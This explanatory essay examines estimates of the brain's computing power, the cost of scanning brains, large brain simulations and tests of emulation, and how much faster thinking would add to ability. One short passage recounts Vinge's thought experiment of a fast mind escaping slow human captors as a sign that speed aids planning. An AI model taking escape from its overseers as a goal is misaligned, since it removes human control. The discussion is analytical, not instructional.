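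Kurzweil's 10¹⁹ comes from the same kind of multiplication, with the same 10¹⁴ synapses as Carlsmith's low column. His result is a million times higher because he assumed 100 signals per second and 1,000 calculations per signal, while Carlsmith's low column has one signal every ten seconds and one calculation per signal. Neuroscientists can measure the firing rate, at least in samples of neurons, but the number of calculations needed per signal depends on what the model may leave out.

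The table leaves out learning, which changes synapses over time, and other signals, including slower chemical ones. Carlsmith's best guess is that these matter to the brain's abilities but add little to the FLOP/s, since many of them are slower or less precise than spikes. He also lists ways the estimate could be far too low. One research group trained a deep neural network (a program with many layers of adjustable values) to reproduce a single neuron's behavior, and the size of that network could suggest 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. A model might also have to update each synapse at regular time steps and not only when a spike arrives. At 1,000 steps a second, a synapse that receives a spike every ten seconds would need 10,000 times as many updates. The estimate could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so modeling each one may be excessive.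 Carlsmith found the reasons for a lower estimate more persuasive, though he notes that it is easier to show that an amount of computing power is enough than to show that it is necessary.

His second method follows Moravec in comparing part of the brain with a program that does the same job. Estimates vary widely even for the retina, which does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling their figures up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

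Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognize about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, but calls both numbers "very made-up". The visual cortex is 1–10% of the brain, so the task would use between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain, and the estimate for the whole brain would be 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Eric Drexler, an engineer, compared several narrow AI tasks with matching brain functions and, according to AI Impacts, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

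The brain's energy use suggests a rough upper limit on its operations per second. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature, and ordinary computers erase bits whenever they calculate. At that minimum, a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could do about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second if it erased one bit per operation, or about 10²¹ if it erased eight. But physics alone doesn't cap the computing power needed to match the brain, because the brain may not work by anything resembling FLOP, and a machine can in theory do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith accepts the limit as probably high enough, partly because several of his experts were confident that it was.

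Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are one person's judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

### Which details matter

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had instead asked how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain. They considered a series of models, each with more biological detail than the last. Participants in their workshop thought three levels of detail were the most plausible. AI Impacts gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for these levels as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The table also includes one coarser level and one finer level.

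| What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s in real time |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each section | 10²⁵ |
| States and locations of groups of proteins | 10³⁰ |

At the electrical level, Sandberg and Bostrom's model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ sections and performs 1,000 FLOP on each section 10,000 times a second, for a total of 10²² FLOP per second. At the protein level, it updates 10²¹ quantities a million times a second. Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated that simulating every molecule separately would take 10⁴³ FLOP per second.

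Better measurements would hardly narrow the range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, because the estimates differ in what they assume a model can omit. Even with an exact count of every synapse in a brain, they would still be fifteen powers of ten apart. Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still lists what a model can omit as a central unresolved question. It mentions particular proteins, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond as details that may be necessary. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues consider this a matter for experiment, in which researchers would build models of small brains with and without a given detail and see whether the behavior changes.

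How much detail is needed also depends on the purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or report that it was missing. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ is for a system that can do what people do, which doesn't require any particular person's memories, so his figure can be right even if an emulation needs a million times more computing power.

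### Traversed edges per second

Operations per second don't measure how fast a computer moves information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes measuring this in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from Graph 500, a test that scores supercomputers by how many links ("edges") they follow each second while exploring a large random network of points. In the brain, neurons are the points and synapses the links, and a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain traverses between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ edges per second. Sequoia, the best machine on the November 2014 Graph 500 list, reached 2.3 × 10¹³, slightly above the bottom of that range.

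The comparison assumes that following a link in the test is about as demanding as passing on a spike, and that the shape of the network makes little difference. The largest test networks had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons, but each point had about 32 links, compared with several thousand for a neuron.

AI Impacts regards the estimate as a fairly independent complement to those in FLOP/s. It is independent of Moravec's estimate but has a lot in common with Carlsmith's main one, which also begins by multiplying synapses by spikes per second. The new information is the ratio used to convert edges to FLOP, which replaces Carlsmith's guess of 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike. Eight supercomputers that AI Impacts examined did a fairly consistent 500 to 600 FLOP for each edge they could traverse. At that rate, the brain's edges correspond to about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.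 But the ratio reflects what supercomputer buyers wanted, and they were paying for arithmetic, so a brain could have a very different one. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared communication in the brain with that in a single V100, a $10,000 graphics processor, and found the brain's about equal or lower. That would suggest 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

Later work supports the emphasis on communication, at least for emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing speed.

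### From operations to ability

AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, have reached about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision since 2022. If Carlsmith's best guess is right, one of them can do enough arithmetic per second for a human mind. But it can't do anything without a program, and its abilities depend on which program it runs. The same accelerator, with the same FLOP/s, can forecast rain, play chess or write essays, and its owner can improve the essays by installing a newer language model.

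Estimates of a person's speed depend on whether they count the brain's internal activity, the calculations a person can do, or the choices a person can express. Moravec estimated that a person doing general-purpose calculation, following instructions as a computer does, manages less than one instruction per second. ZME Science reports on a review by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology, who used a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and similar tasks to estimate the speed of human thought and action at about 10 bits per second. Neither figure contradicts the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, because neither counts the brain's internal work in recognizing a face or choosing a word.

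If operations per second measured cognitive ability, more capable people's brains should perform more of them. Adults differ greatly in what they can do, but their neuron and synapse counts probably differ by a factor of two or so. Carlsmith's central range covers a factor of 10,000, so this method would give the same estimate for a professor of mathematics and someone who never mastered fractions.

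Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined dozens of brain-scan studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. People whose brains are larger than 84% of other people's would score, on average, less than 4 IQ points above the mean. Human brains are all fairly similar in size, so this weak correlation doesn't rule out a strong effect from much larger differences.

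Comparisons between species cover a wider range, and they don't put people at the top. In 2014, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total of about 86 billion. Moravec's scaling by size would also give an elephant about three times a person's MIPS. People rank above elephants if we count only neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that does much of the work of planning and reasoning. About 98% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and its cortex has only 5.6 billion, compared with 16 billion in a person's. But the long-finned pilot whale has more than either, with about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex by one count. Someone could find a further correction for whales, but they would be choosing what to count based on which animal they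 already knew to be cleverer.

### What a sufficient figure is good for

Carlsmith could accept all of this. He estimates how much computing power would be enough for human abilities given the right software, which doesn't imply that every machine or animal with that much computing power has those abilities. He also avoids calling any figure "equivalent" to the brain, because he thinks the word covers several different ideas. The question of how many bricks a steel bridge equals, for example, has no clear answer until someone says what the comparison is for.

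The reply is sound, but it makes the estimate much less useful for setting dates. Forecasters can't infer when the software will arrive from when there will be sufficient hardware. The estimate also isn't a minimum, so a program that needs less computing power could reach human-level AI sooner. When the best computers were far below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Moravec could at least argue that they were probably too slow for human-level AI. He deserves some credit for this, since AI did improve rapidly as hardware approached his figure. Now that a single accelerator reaches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, forecasters can no longer use that threshold to predict a date.

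The estimate is also used in forecasts of how much computing it takes to create an AI system. Carlsmith wrote his report partly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was investigating when developers could afford to train systems of various sizes. Training a system can take vastly more computing than running it. In Carlsmith's example, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify an image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a machine with one brain's worth of computing would take about 190 years to perform the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP needed to train the 100-billion-parameter language model. These forecasts therefore also need an assumption about how much training a brain-sized system requires. That amount is at least as uncertain as the brain estimate, and better training methods would change it.

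Forecasters can tolerate large errors in the brain estimate because hardware has improved exponentially. If computing power per dollar grows tenfold every four years, the rate AI Impacts assumed for traversed edges, then Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ changes the date of affordable hardware by only 16 years. The range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ changes it by 60. Errors in the price trend can matter just as much. In figures that AI Impacts reproduces, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would buy enough computing to emulate a human brain's individual spikes by 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and by 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. Emulation at the electrical level, which takes 10,000 times as much computation, would come only 14 years later on the supercomputer trend.

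## How fast brains can be scanned and emulations run

To emulate a particular brain, researchers first need a map of it, and with current methods they can only make one after death. They fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of all the neurons and the connections between them.

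The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometres wide, so brain images need a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of tissue contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Images of a mouse brain, which is about 500 cubic millimetres, would take up roughly an exabyte (10¹⁸ bytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much. The world's total digital storage was an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. Compression could shrink the images up to 128-fold.

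### The price of a mouse brain

Microscopes, like supercomputers, rarely sustain their peak speeds. The most advanced electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and record up to 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million once stoppages and sample changes are included. Even at the higher average, one microscope images less than a fiftieth of a cubic millimetre a day. At that rate, twenty microscopes would take about four years to image a mouse brain and about 9,500 years to image a human one.

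Imaging a brain costs much less than proofreading the resulting map. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated what it would take to map all 70 million neurons of a mouse. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, with the whole project taking up to 17 years. Proofreading would therefore cost $100–300 per neuron.

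According to Asimov Press, three advances have made a complete map of a mouse brain possible in about five years for $100 million. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its details. Protein barcodes give each neuron its own combination of colors, so software can match the pieces of a broken trace. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, does much of the proofreading.

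The new price works out at about $1.40 per neuron, including imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a proofreader needs about 40 hours to correct the local branches of one pyramidal neuron in the mouse cortex, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. PATHFINDER's developers report an 84-fold gain in throughput on high-quality images, which would reduce that to about $5. Pyramidal neurons are among the hardest to trace, so the average cost per neuron should be lower. Even so, the $100 million depends on gains that nobody has shown on a whole mammalian brain. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre, and people have fully proofread only about 2% of its neurons.

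Voxels per second are a poor way to compare scanners because voxels differ in size. In a 2025 demonstration of expansion microscopy, a standard light microscope recorded 17 million voxels a second, about a twelfth of the average rate of the best electron microscopes. But its voxels were larger, so it covered tissue at about a fifth of their speed, using much cheaper equipment.

### What a connectome leaves out

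A faster scanner would produce the same kind of wiring map sooner, but the map doesn't determine how the neurons behave. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Computer models can now reproduce the worm's zigzag crawl and some simple responses to its surroundings, but not everything it does, which includes learning to associate a smell with food.

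Electron microscope images show where neurons meet, but little about which chemicals cross the gap or about the membrane channels that make a neuron easy or hard to excite. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how the signals spread, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses.

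Better images can fill part of this gap. In mouse cortex, the size of a synapse reliably indicates its strength, and expansion microscopy can label particular proteins in the same tissue that it images. But researchers have to measure living neurons to discover each rule linking structure to function, and they can only record a small part of a mammal's brain at once. The largest recordings cover about a million mouse neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, at about one reading per second, which is too slow to distinguish individual spikes lasting about a thousandth of a second.

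Even a perfect recording of neural activity could leave it unclear which neurons drive which. If neurons A and B always fire together, A might be driving B, or a third neuron might be driving both. To find out, researchers have to activate A alone and see whether B responds. A model built on the wrong guess may match every recording of normal activity and then fail in a situation the animal didn't meet during recording.

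### The largest simulations

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it matches them through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. No model of a whole mammalian brain is an emulation yet, because nobody has a complete mammalian connectome to build one from. The large simulations still show how fast computers can run networks of that size.

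Neuroscientists usually report the "real-time factor", the seconds of computing needed for each second of simulated brain activity. It is the inverse of the speed-up factor, so a real-time factor of 100 is a speed-up factor of 0.01.

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in China built a model with 86 billion neurons, the same number as a human brain, and ran it on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that each second of brain activity took 65, 78.8 or 118.8 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired about 7, 15 or 30 times a second, respectively. The model has no single speed, even on the same machine, because more frequent firing takes longer to compute. The longest run that Asimov Press mentions simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, which took about ten hours.

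The Fudan team reached this speed by simplifying its model. The simulated neurons had about 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons have, and the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes a simulation of the same size that advances in steps of one millisecond. Steps of a tenth of a millisecond are more typical and would require ten times as many updates.

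*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation with as many neurons as Fudan's and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion. It ran on China's LineShine supercomputer, with about 4.7 million neurons on each of 18,432 nodes (the separate computers within it). The simulation's wiring also came from MRI data.

A 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer used much more computing power per neuron than the LineShine simulation. It ran 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 60 neurons per node. LineShine's nodes are newer and more powerful, but much of the difference probably arises because the Fugaku model's neurons follow the biophysics of real cells.

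Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that JUPITER, a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons, about as many as the human cerebral cortex, and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as Feng and colleagues' simulation. This is a projection, although Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported it as a demonstration. The team's tests on an Italian machine used up to 1,024 GPUs and, at the scale they report in most detail, about 230 million neurons. For larger sizes, a few processors built their share of the network without simulating any activity, which shows whether the network would fit in memory but not how fast it would run.

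Golosio and colleagues did measure the speed of a much smaller model, which covers patches of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque's cortex. On 32 GPUs, it ran about 15 times slower than real time. The model ignores the shape of neurons and treats each one as a point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Reported speed |
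|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Simplified spiking | 65 to 119 times slower than life |
| Human brain, LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Spiking | 24.44 petaFLOP/s |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | 7.31 petaFLOP/s (estimate) |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs | 4.13 million | 24.2 billion | Point | 15 times slower than life |
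| Human cortex, JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Projection of size only |

The two speeds in petaFLOP/s can't be compared with the slowdowns, because the models differ in how detailed they are and how often their neurons fire. A more detailed model could sustain more FLOP/s and still run more slowly.

### Why more FLOP/s would not help much

The LineShine nodes used in the simulation by Feng and colleagues have a combined peak of about 2.2 exaFLOP/s, but the simulation sustained only 1.1% of that, or about 24 petaFLOP/s. This is close to the machine's 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG, a test that depends on fetching data from memory. A supercomputer's HPCG score is therefore a much better guide than its TOP500 rank to how fast it would run a brain.

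A processor simulating a brain spends most of its time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the computer has to find its thousands of synapses, whose targets are scattered across memory, and then do only a few operations for each. Many of the targets are on other chips, so the chips exchange huge numbers of very short messages. In the LineShine simulation, the average message was 357 bytes. Network links work best with packets of several kilobytes, and Feng and colleagues calculate that messages this short would use only about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Their program therefore bundles messages going the same way.

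Memory size is also a limit. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes about 0.1 petaFLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single modern GPU can do the arithmetic, but the largest GPUs hold only 288 gigabytes, so the model needs four to seven of them. Splitting the model across more chips adds communication between them. Feng and colleagues save memory by recalculating synapses when they are needed, which makes sense on a machine with spare computing power.

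The imbalance has been growing for decades. Peak FLOP/s improve about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth improves 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that is a 243-fold gain in arithmetic but only about 10-fold for memory and 5-fold for links. A simulation running at a hundredth of normal speed would catch up with life in about 8 years if it improved at the rate of FLOP/s. At the rate of the links, it would take 27. (Buying more chips or writing better software could shorten either wait.)

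Running an emulation faster than a real brain makes delays between chips harder to hide. At a hundred times normal speed, a computer that simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond has one microsecond for each step. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross a single link. Signals in a real brain also take time to travel, so Feng and colleagues send many spikes early. The average connection in their simulation has a delay of about 76 steps, which leaves plenty of time for a message to arrive, but the shortest delay is one step.

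Most brain simulators update every neuron and synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times per second of brain activity. An event-driven simulator updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most synapses are silent most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts computation by a factor of about 100 and also reduces the traffic between chips. Event-driven simulation works less well for detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously, and for very active networks, where tracking events can cancel out the reduction. Few GPU programs support it so far. Where it does work, it reduces the FLOP needed to run a brain model without changing what the model can do.

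### The Eon fly

In March 2026, a co-founder of Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a display of brain activity. The company's chief executive then announced on X that Eon had uploaded a fly, and the posts drew millions of views.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that combines an existing brain model of about 140,000 point neurons, wired according to the fly connectome, with an existing body simulation that has 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the program converts what the body senses into activity in particular sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model, reads a small number of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and moves the body accordingly. For example, when virtual dust collects on the antennae, it activates touch neurons there, the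 activity spreads through the connectome to the neurons for grooming, and the body grooms.

Eon Systems acknowledges in the post that the brain activity from the visual system, which features prominently in the video, is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The team chose some of the links between neurons and movements by hand. Controllers trained to imitate real flies produce the walking movements, and the brain model only steers them and sets the speed. The model largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones. Eon Systems calls the result a platform for research and demonstration, and warns against treating it as proof that wiring alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

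Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that the body hides the brain model's mistakes, because a body that can already walk turns a badly timed signal into a normal step. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argues that a random generator, or a model of a different animal's brain, could also produce movements that look like a fly's. It adds that the virtual world is so simple that there may be only one sensible action at any moment.

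The objection is convincing for walking but weaker for the choice between actions. A random generator could make the body walk, but it would probably also make the fly groom when it was clean and try to eat where there was no food. In Eon's fly, signals have to pass through the connectome to reach the right command neurons. One could test how much the wiring contributes by shuffling the connections and checking whether the fly still grooms and feeds at the right times. If it does, the wiring contributes very little. If it doesn't, the demonstration shows that the wiring carries useful information about a few behaviors, which earlier work on the brain model had already shown without a body, but the fly still wouldn't be an upload.

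### Testing whether a model behaves like the brain

For their JUPITER estimate, Golosio and colleagues enlarged a random network, in which any neuron can in principle connect to any other. Such a network is fine for testing a computer. With 20 billion neurons, it would match the human cortex in size and might run just as fast as a model with realistic wiring, but there is no reason to expect it to recognize a face or add two numbers. Neuron counts and speed-up factors can't distinguish it from a working brain, so they aren't evidence of ability until other tests show that the model behaves like the brain it represents.

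ZAPBench tests whether a model can predict brain activity. It uses recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, with one reading per second. A model is given 10 seconds of activity and must predict the next 30. Its score is the average size of its errors for each neuron. A perfect score isn't a reasonable target, because a brain doesn't respond identically to the same situation twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested accepting errors smaller than this natural variation.

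Readings taken once a second miss the timing of individual spikes, and a model can predict activity without working like a brain. Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks predicted the worms' brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. The networks contained no information about the worms' wiring and had no worm-like neurons. In Zanichelli and colleagues' terms, they were simulations, however accurate their predictions. Brain scans are an even weaker check. The Fudan team fitted its model to functional MRI, which combines the signals of tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre, so very different models could produce the same scan.

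Intervention tests are harder for a model to pass by accident. Researchers can switch a group of neurons on or off in an animal, do the same in the model, and compare the results. A model that captures the causes of the brain's activity should match the animal's response, but one that has only learned the usual patterns of activity can't be expected to.

Embodied tests compare behavior instead. Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behavior from the real animal's, even in places it has never been. An artificial beaver would have to build dams, and a virtual fly would have to dodge threats in flight. The test is still mostly a proposal. It would assess the brain model only if the body didn't supply the skill being tested, so Eon's walking wouldn't count.

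The Carboncopies Foundation considers matching behavior insufficient and wants an emulated fly's neurons to fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. This requirement is useful even to someone interested only in ability, because matching internal causes are the main reason to expect an emulation to succeed at untested tasks. A model that solves every problem a person can solve is just as capable whatever happens inside it, but nobody can test every problem. Without matching causes, each ability needs its own test, as with any other AI system.

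Some of an emulation's failures can be predicted without testing it. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates of the hardware needed to emulate a human brain leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store what a person learns. An emulation built to that specification couldn't form new memories. However fast it ran, it would score zero for long-term memory storage on the 2025 definition of AGI, as GPT-5 did.

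## What faster thinking adds to ability

The largest brain simulations still run slower than real time, and none of them is an emulation. Suppose engineers solved both problems and ran an emulation of a competent adult thousands of times faster than the original brain. It would reach the same conclusions as the original person, but sooner. How much that adds to its ability depends on what limited the person.

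### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, the reading group's post, summarizes the three forms of superintelligence described in Bostrom's book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work they can split up and do at the same time. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people do things that other animals can't.

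In the book, Bostrom writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. These figures are roughly right. At the lower speed, ten hours of reading would take 3.6 seconds, and a four-hour afternoon would provide 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work. At the higher speed, an eight-hour day would equal 913 years without a break. He also imagines watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though at 10,000 times normal speed a one-metre fall, which lasts 0.45 seconds, would feel like 75 minutes. But the mind could finish a thesis in an afternoon only if the work required nothing but reading and thinking. If it had to observe how oak trees grow, it would still have to wait for them to grow.

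Bostrom expected digital minds to be fast partly because their components could be ten million times faster than neurons. That figure compares one component with one neuron. Modeling a neuron takes many operations, so a whole emulation would gain much less speed unless it ran on a huge number of processors.

The post argues that a fast mind can do at least as well as a comparable group, because it can do the parts of a divided task in turn and has less to communicate. In its example of finding a fact on the internet, a person at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately finish only slightly sooner than one. Groups benefit from people who know different things, but a fast mind could learn those things too, if it had time.

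A commenter under the post doubted that adding minds helps much. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, and by the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organization, saying scientists can't keep up with each other's publications. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries run out. The first graphene experiments needed a sheet of the material and a few wires, but a few years later a publishable experiment required several layers stacked in exact positions. Both explanations fit the decline. A fast mind working alone wouldn't have to keep up with colleagues, but it would still run out of easy discoveries.

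### The fast dog

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the best-known objection to equating speed with intelligence. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. He called a human-level mind with a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and thought that strong superhumanity would be profoundly different. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the AI researcher Toby Walsh applied the argument to chess, saying that no amount of extra speed would let a dog beat a decent human player.

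Biology supports the objection. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, reports that mammals' brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while the frequencies of their main rhythms hardly changed. Faster rhythms therefore don't explain the difference between people and dogs. A dog's cortex has about half a billion neurons, roughly a thirtieth of a person's. If its neurons do similar work at similar rates, an emulated dog cortex running at 30 times normal speed would perform as many operations per second as a human one without gaining human abilities.

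The example of a sped-up dog is less informative about a sped-up person, because a thousand years of human thinking can add up. People had much the same brains a thousand years ago, and most of what they can do now that they couldn't do then depends on what others discovered and wrote down in between, whereas dogs keep no written records. But a person running alone would have only their own notes. Vinge expected any mind of fixed capacity to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and a mind running at a million times normal speed would go through three thousand years in about 26 hours.

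Vinge still took weak superhumanity seriously. He imagined being locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and had little doubt that he could find a way out within a few years of his own time. Each of those years would be about 32 seconds for the captors. Many people could plan an escape given enough time, so extra speed would help here.

### Running a better mind by hand

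The dog argument has a mathematical reply. In 1936 Alan Turing based his definition of computation on a person following fixed rules with pencil and paper, and proved that a single machine could carry out any such rules it was given. A person who can follow rules, with unlimited paper and time, can therefore compute anything a computer can. If a quality superintelligence is a program, a person could run it by hand. On this view, dogs fail because they can't follow the rules, and minds that can follow them differ only in speed and memory. The physicist David Deutsch argues along these lines in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011).

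The reply nearly works for chess. A 1994 personal computer with a modern program could have matched Kasparov. Running at 30 million instructions per second, it would use about 5.4 billion instructions in the three minutes a player might spend on a move. A person following the program by hand would take 171 years per move at one instruction per second, which is faster than Moravec thought people could manage. At a million times normal speed, the same person would need 90 minutes per move and would play as well as Kasparov without understanding chess. At 10,000 times normal speed, each move would take six days.

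Running a mind by hand is much harder. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person doing one operation per second would need 32 million years to work through one second of thought, or 32 years at a million times normal speed. Memory is also a problem. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) calculate that the brain's synapses could store at most about 50 terabytes, and estimate that people take in about 10 bits per second. At that rate, reading 50 terabytes would take 1.6 million years.

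In principle, more hardware could provide the time and the memory. The larger gap in the argument is that Turing's proof doesn't identify the program to run. A search could try every possible program in order of length, but each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, so a millionfold speed-up would only reach programs about 20 bits longer, or two and a half characters of text. Researchers found good chess programs over several decades by having ideas and testing them, and a fast team might find the program for a better mind in the same way. This is why Bostrom says that the three forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach" even though they are directly good at different tasks. Finding such a program is more plausible for a fast person than for a fast dog, because people have already written programs that play chess better than they do.

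### Time spent waiting

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If w is the share of a project spent waiting for the outside world and s is the speed-up of the thinking, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

A five-year project might involve four years of thinking and one year of waiting for deliveries, experiments and replies. At 10,000 times normal speed, the thinking takes three and a half hours, but the waiting still takes a year. The project finishes about five times faster, and raising the speed-up to a million makes almost no further difference.

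| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 10,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 99 times | 100 times |
| 0.01% | 10 times | 5,000 times | 9,900 times |

Fast minds would also have to wait for people. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for working with AI agents, puts the limit on how fast a person can give instructions at about 20 bits per second, roughly the rate of speech. A 200-word instruction takes 75 seconds to say at 160 words per minute. To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, that would seem like almost nine days. An agent can reply more quickly by drawing a diagram, but this doesn't shorten its wait for the person's instructions.

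Amdahl's formula is too pessimistic because it assumes a fixed amount of waiting, which a fast thinker could reduce. Such a thinker could spend a subjective decade planning one experiment to replace ten ordinary ones, run several experiments at once, or simulate some of them. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that it might also use a tiny body or live in a virtual world, where things happen faster. If all this cut the year of waiting to a month, the project would be about 60 times faster. But thinking can't replace information that nobody has collected yet, and a study of patients' health after five years still takes five years.

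### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence measure with Shane Legg, tried to separate speed from intelligence. He uses "speed explosion" for a rapid increase in computing resources and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He repeats a familiar argument for a speed explosion. If computers double in speed every two years and then take over the research themselves, their first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, when speed would become infinite if physics allowed it, which Hutter thinks unlikely. The argument is only about speed, so it gives no reason to expect better thinking.

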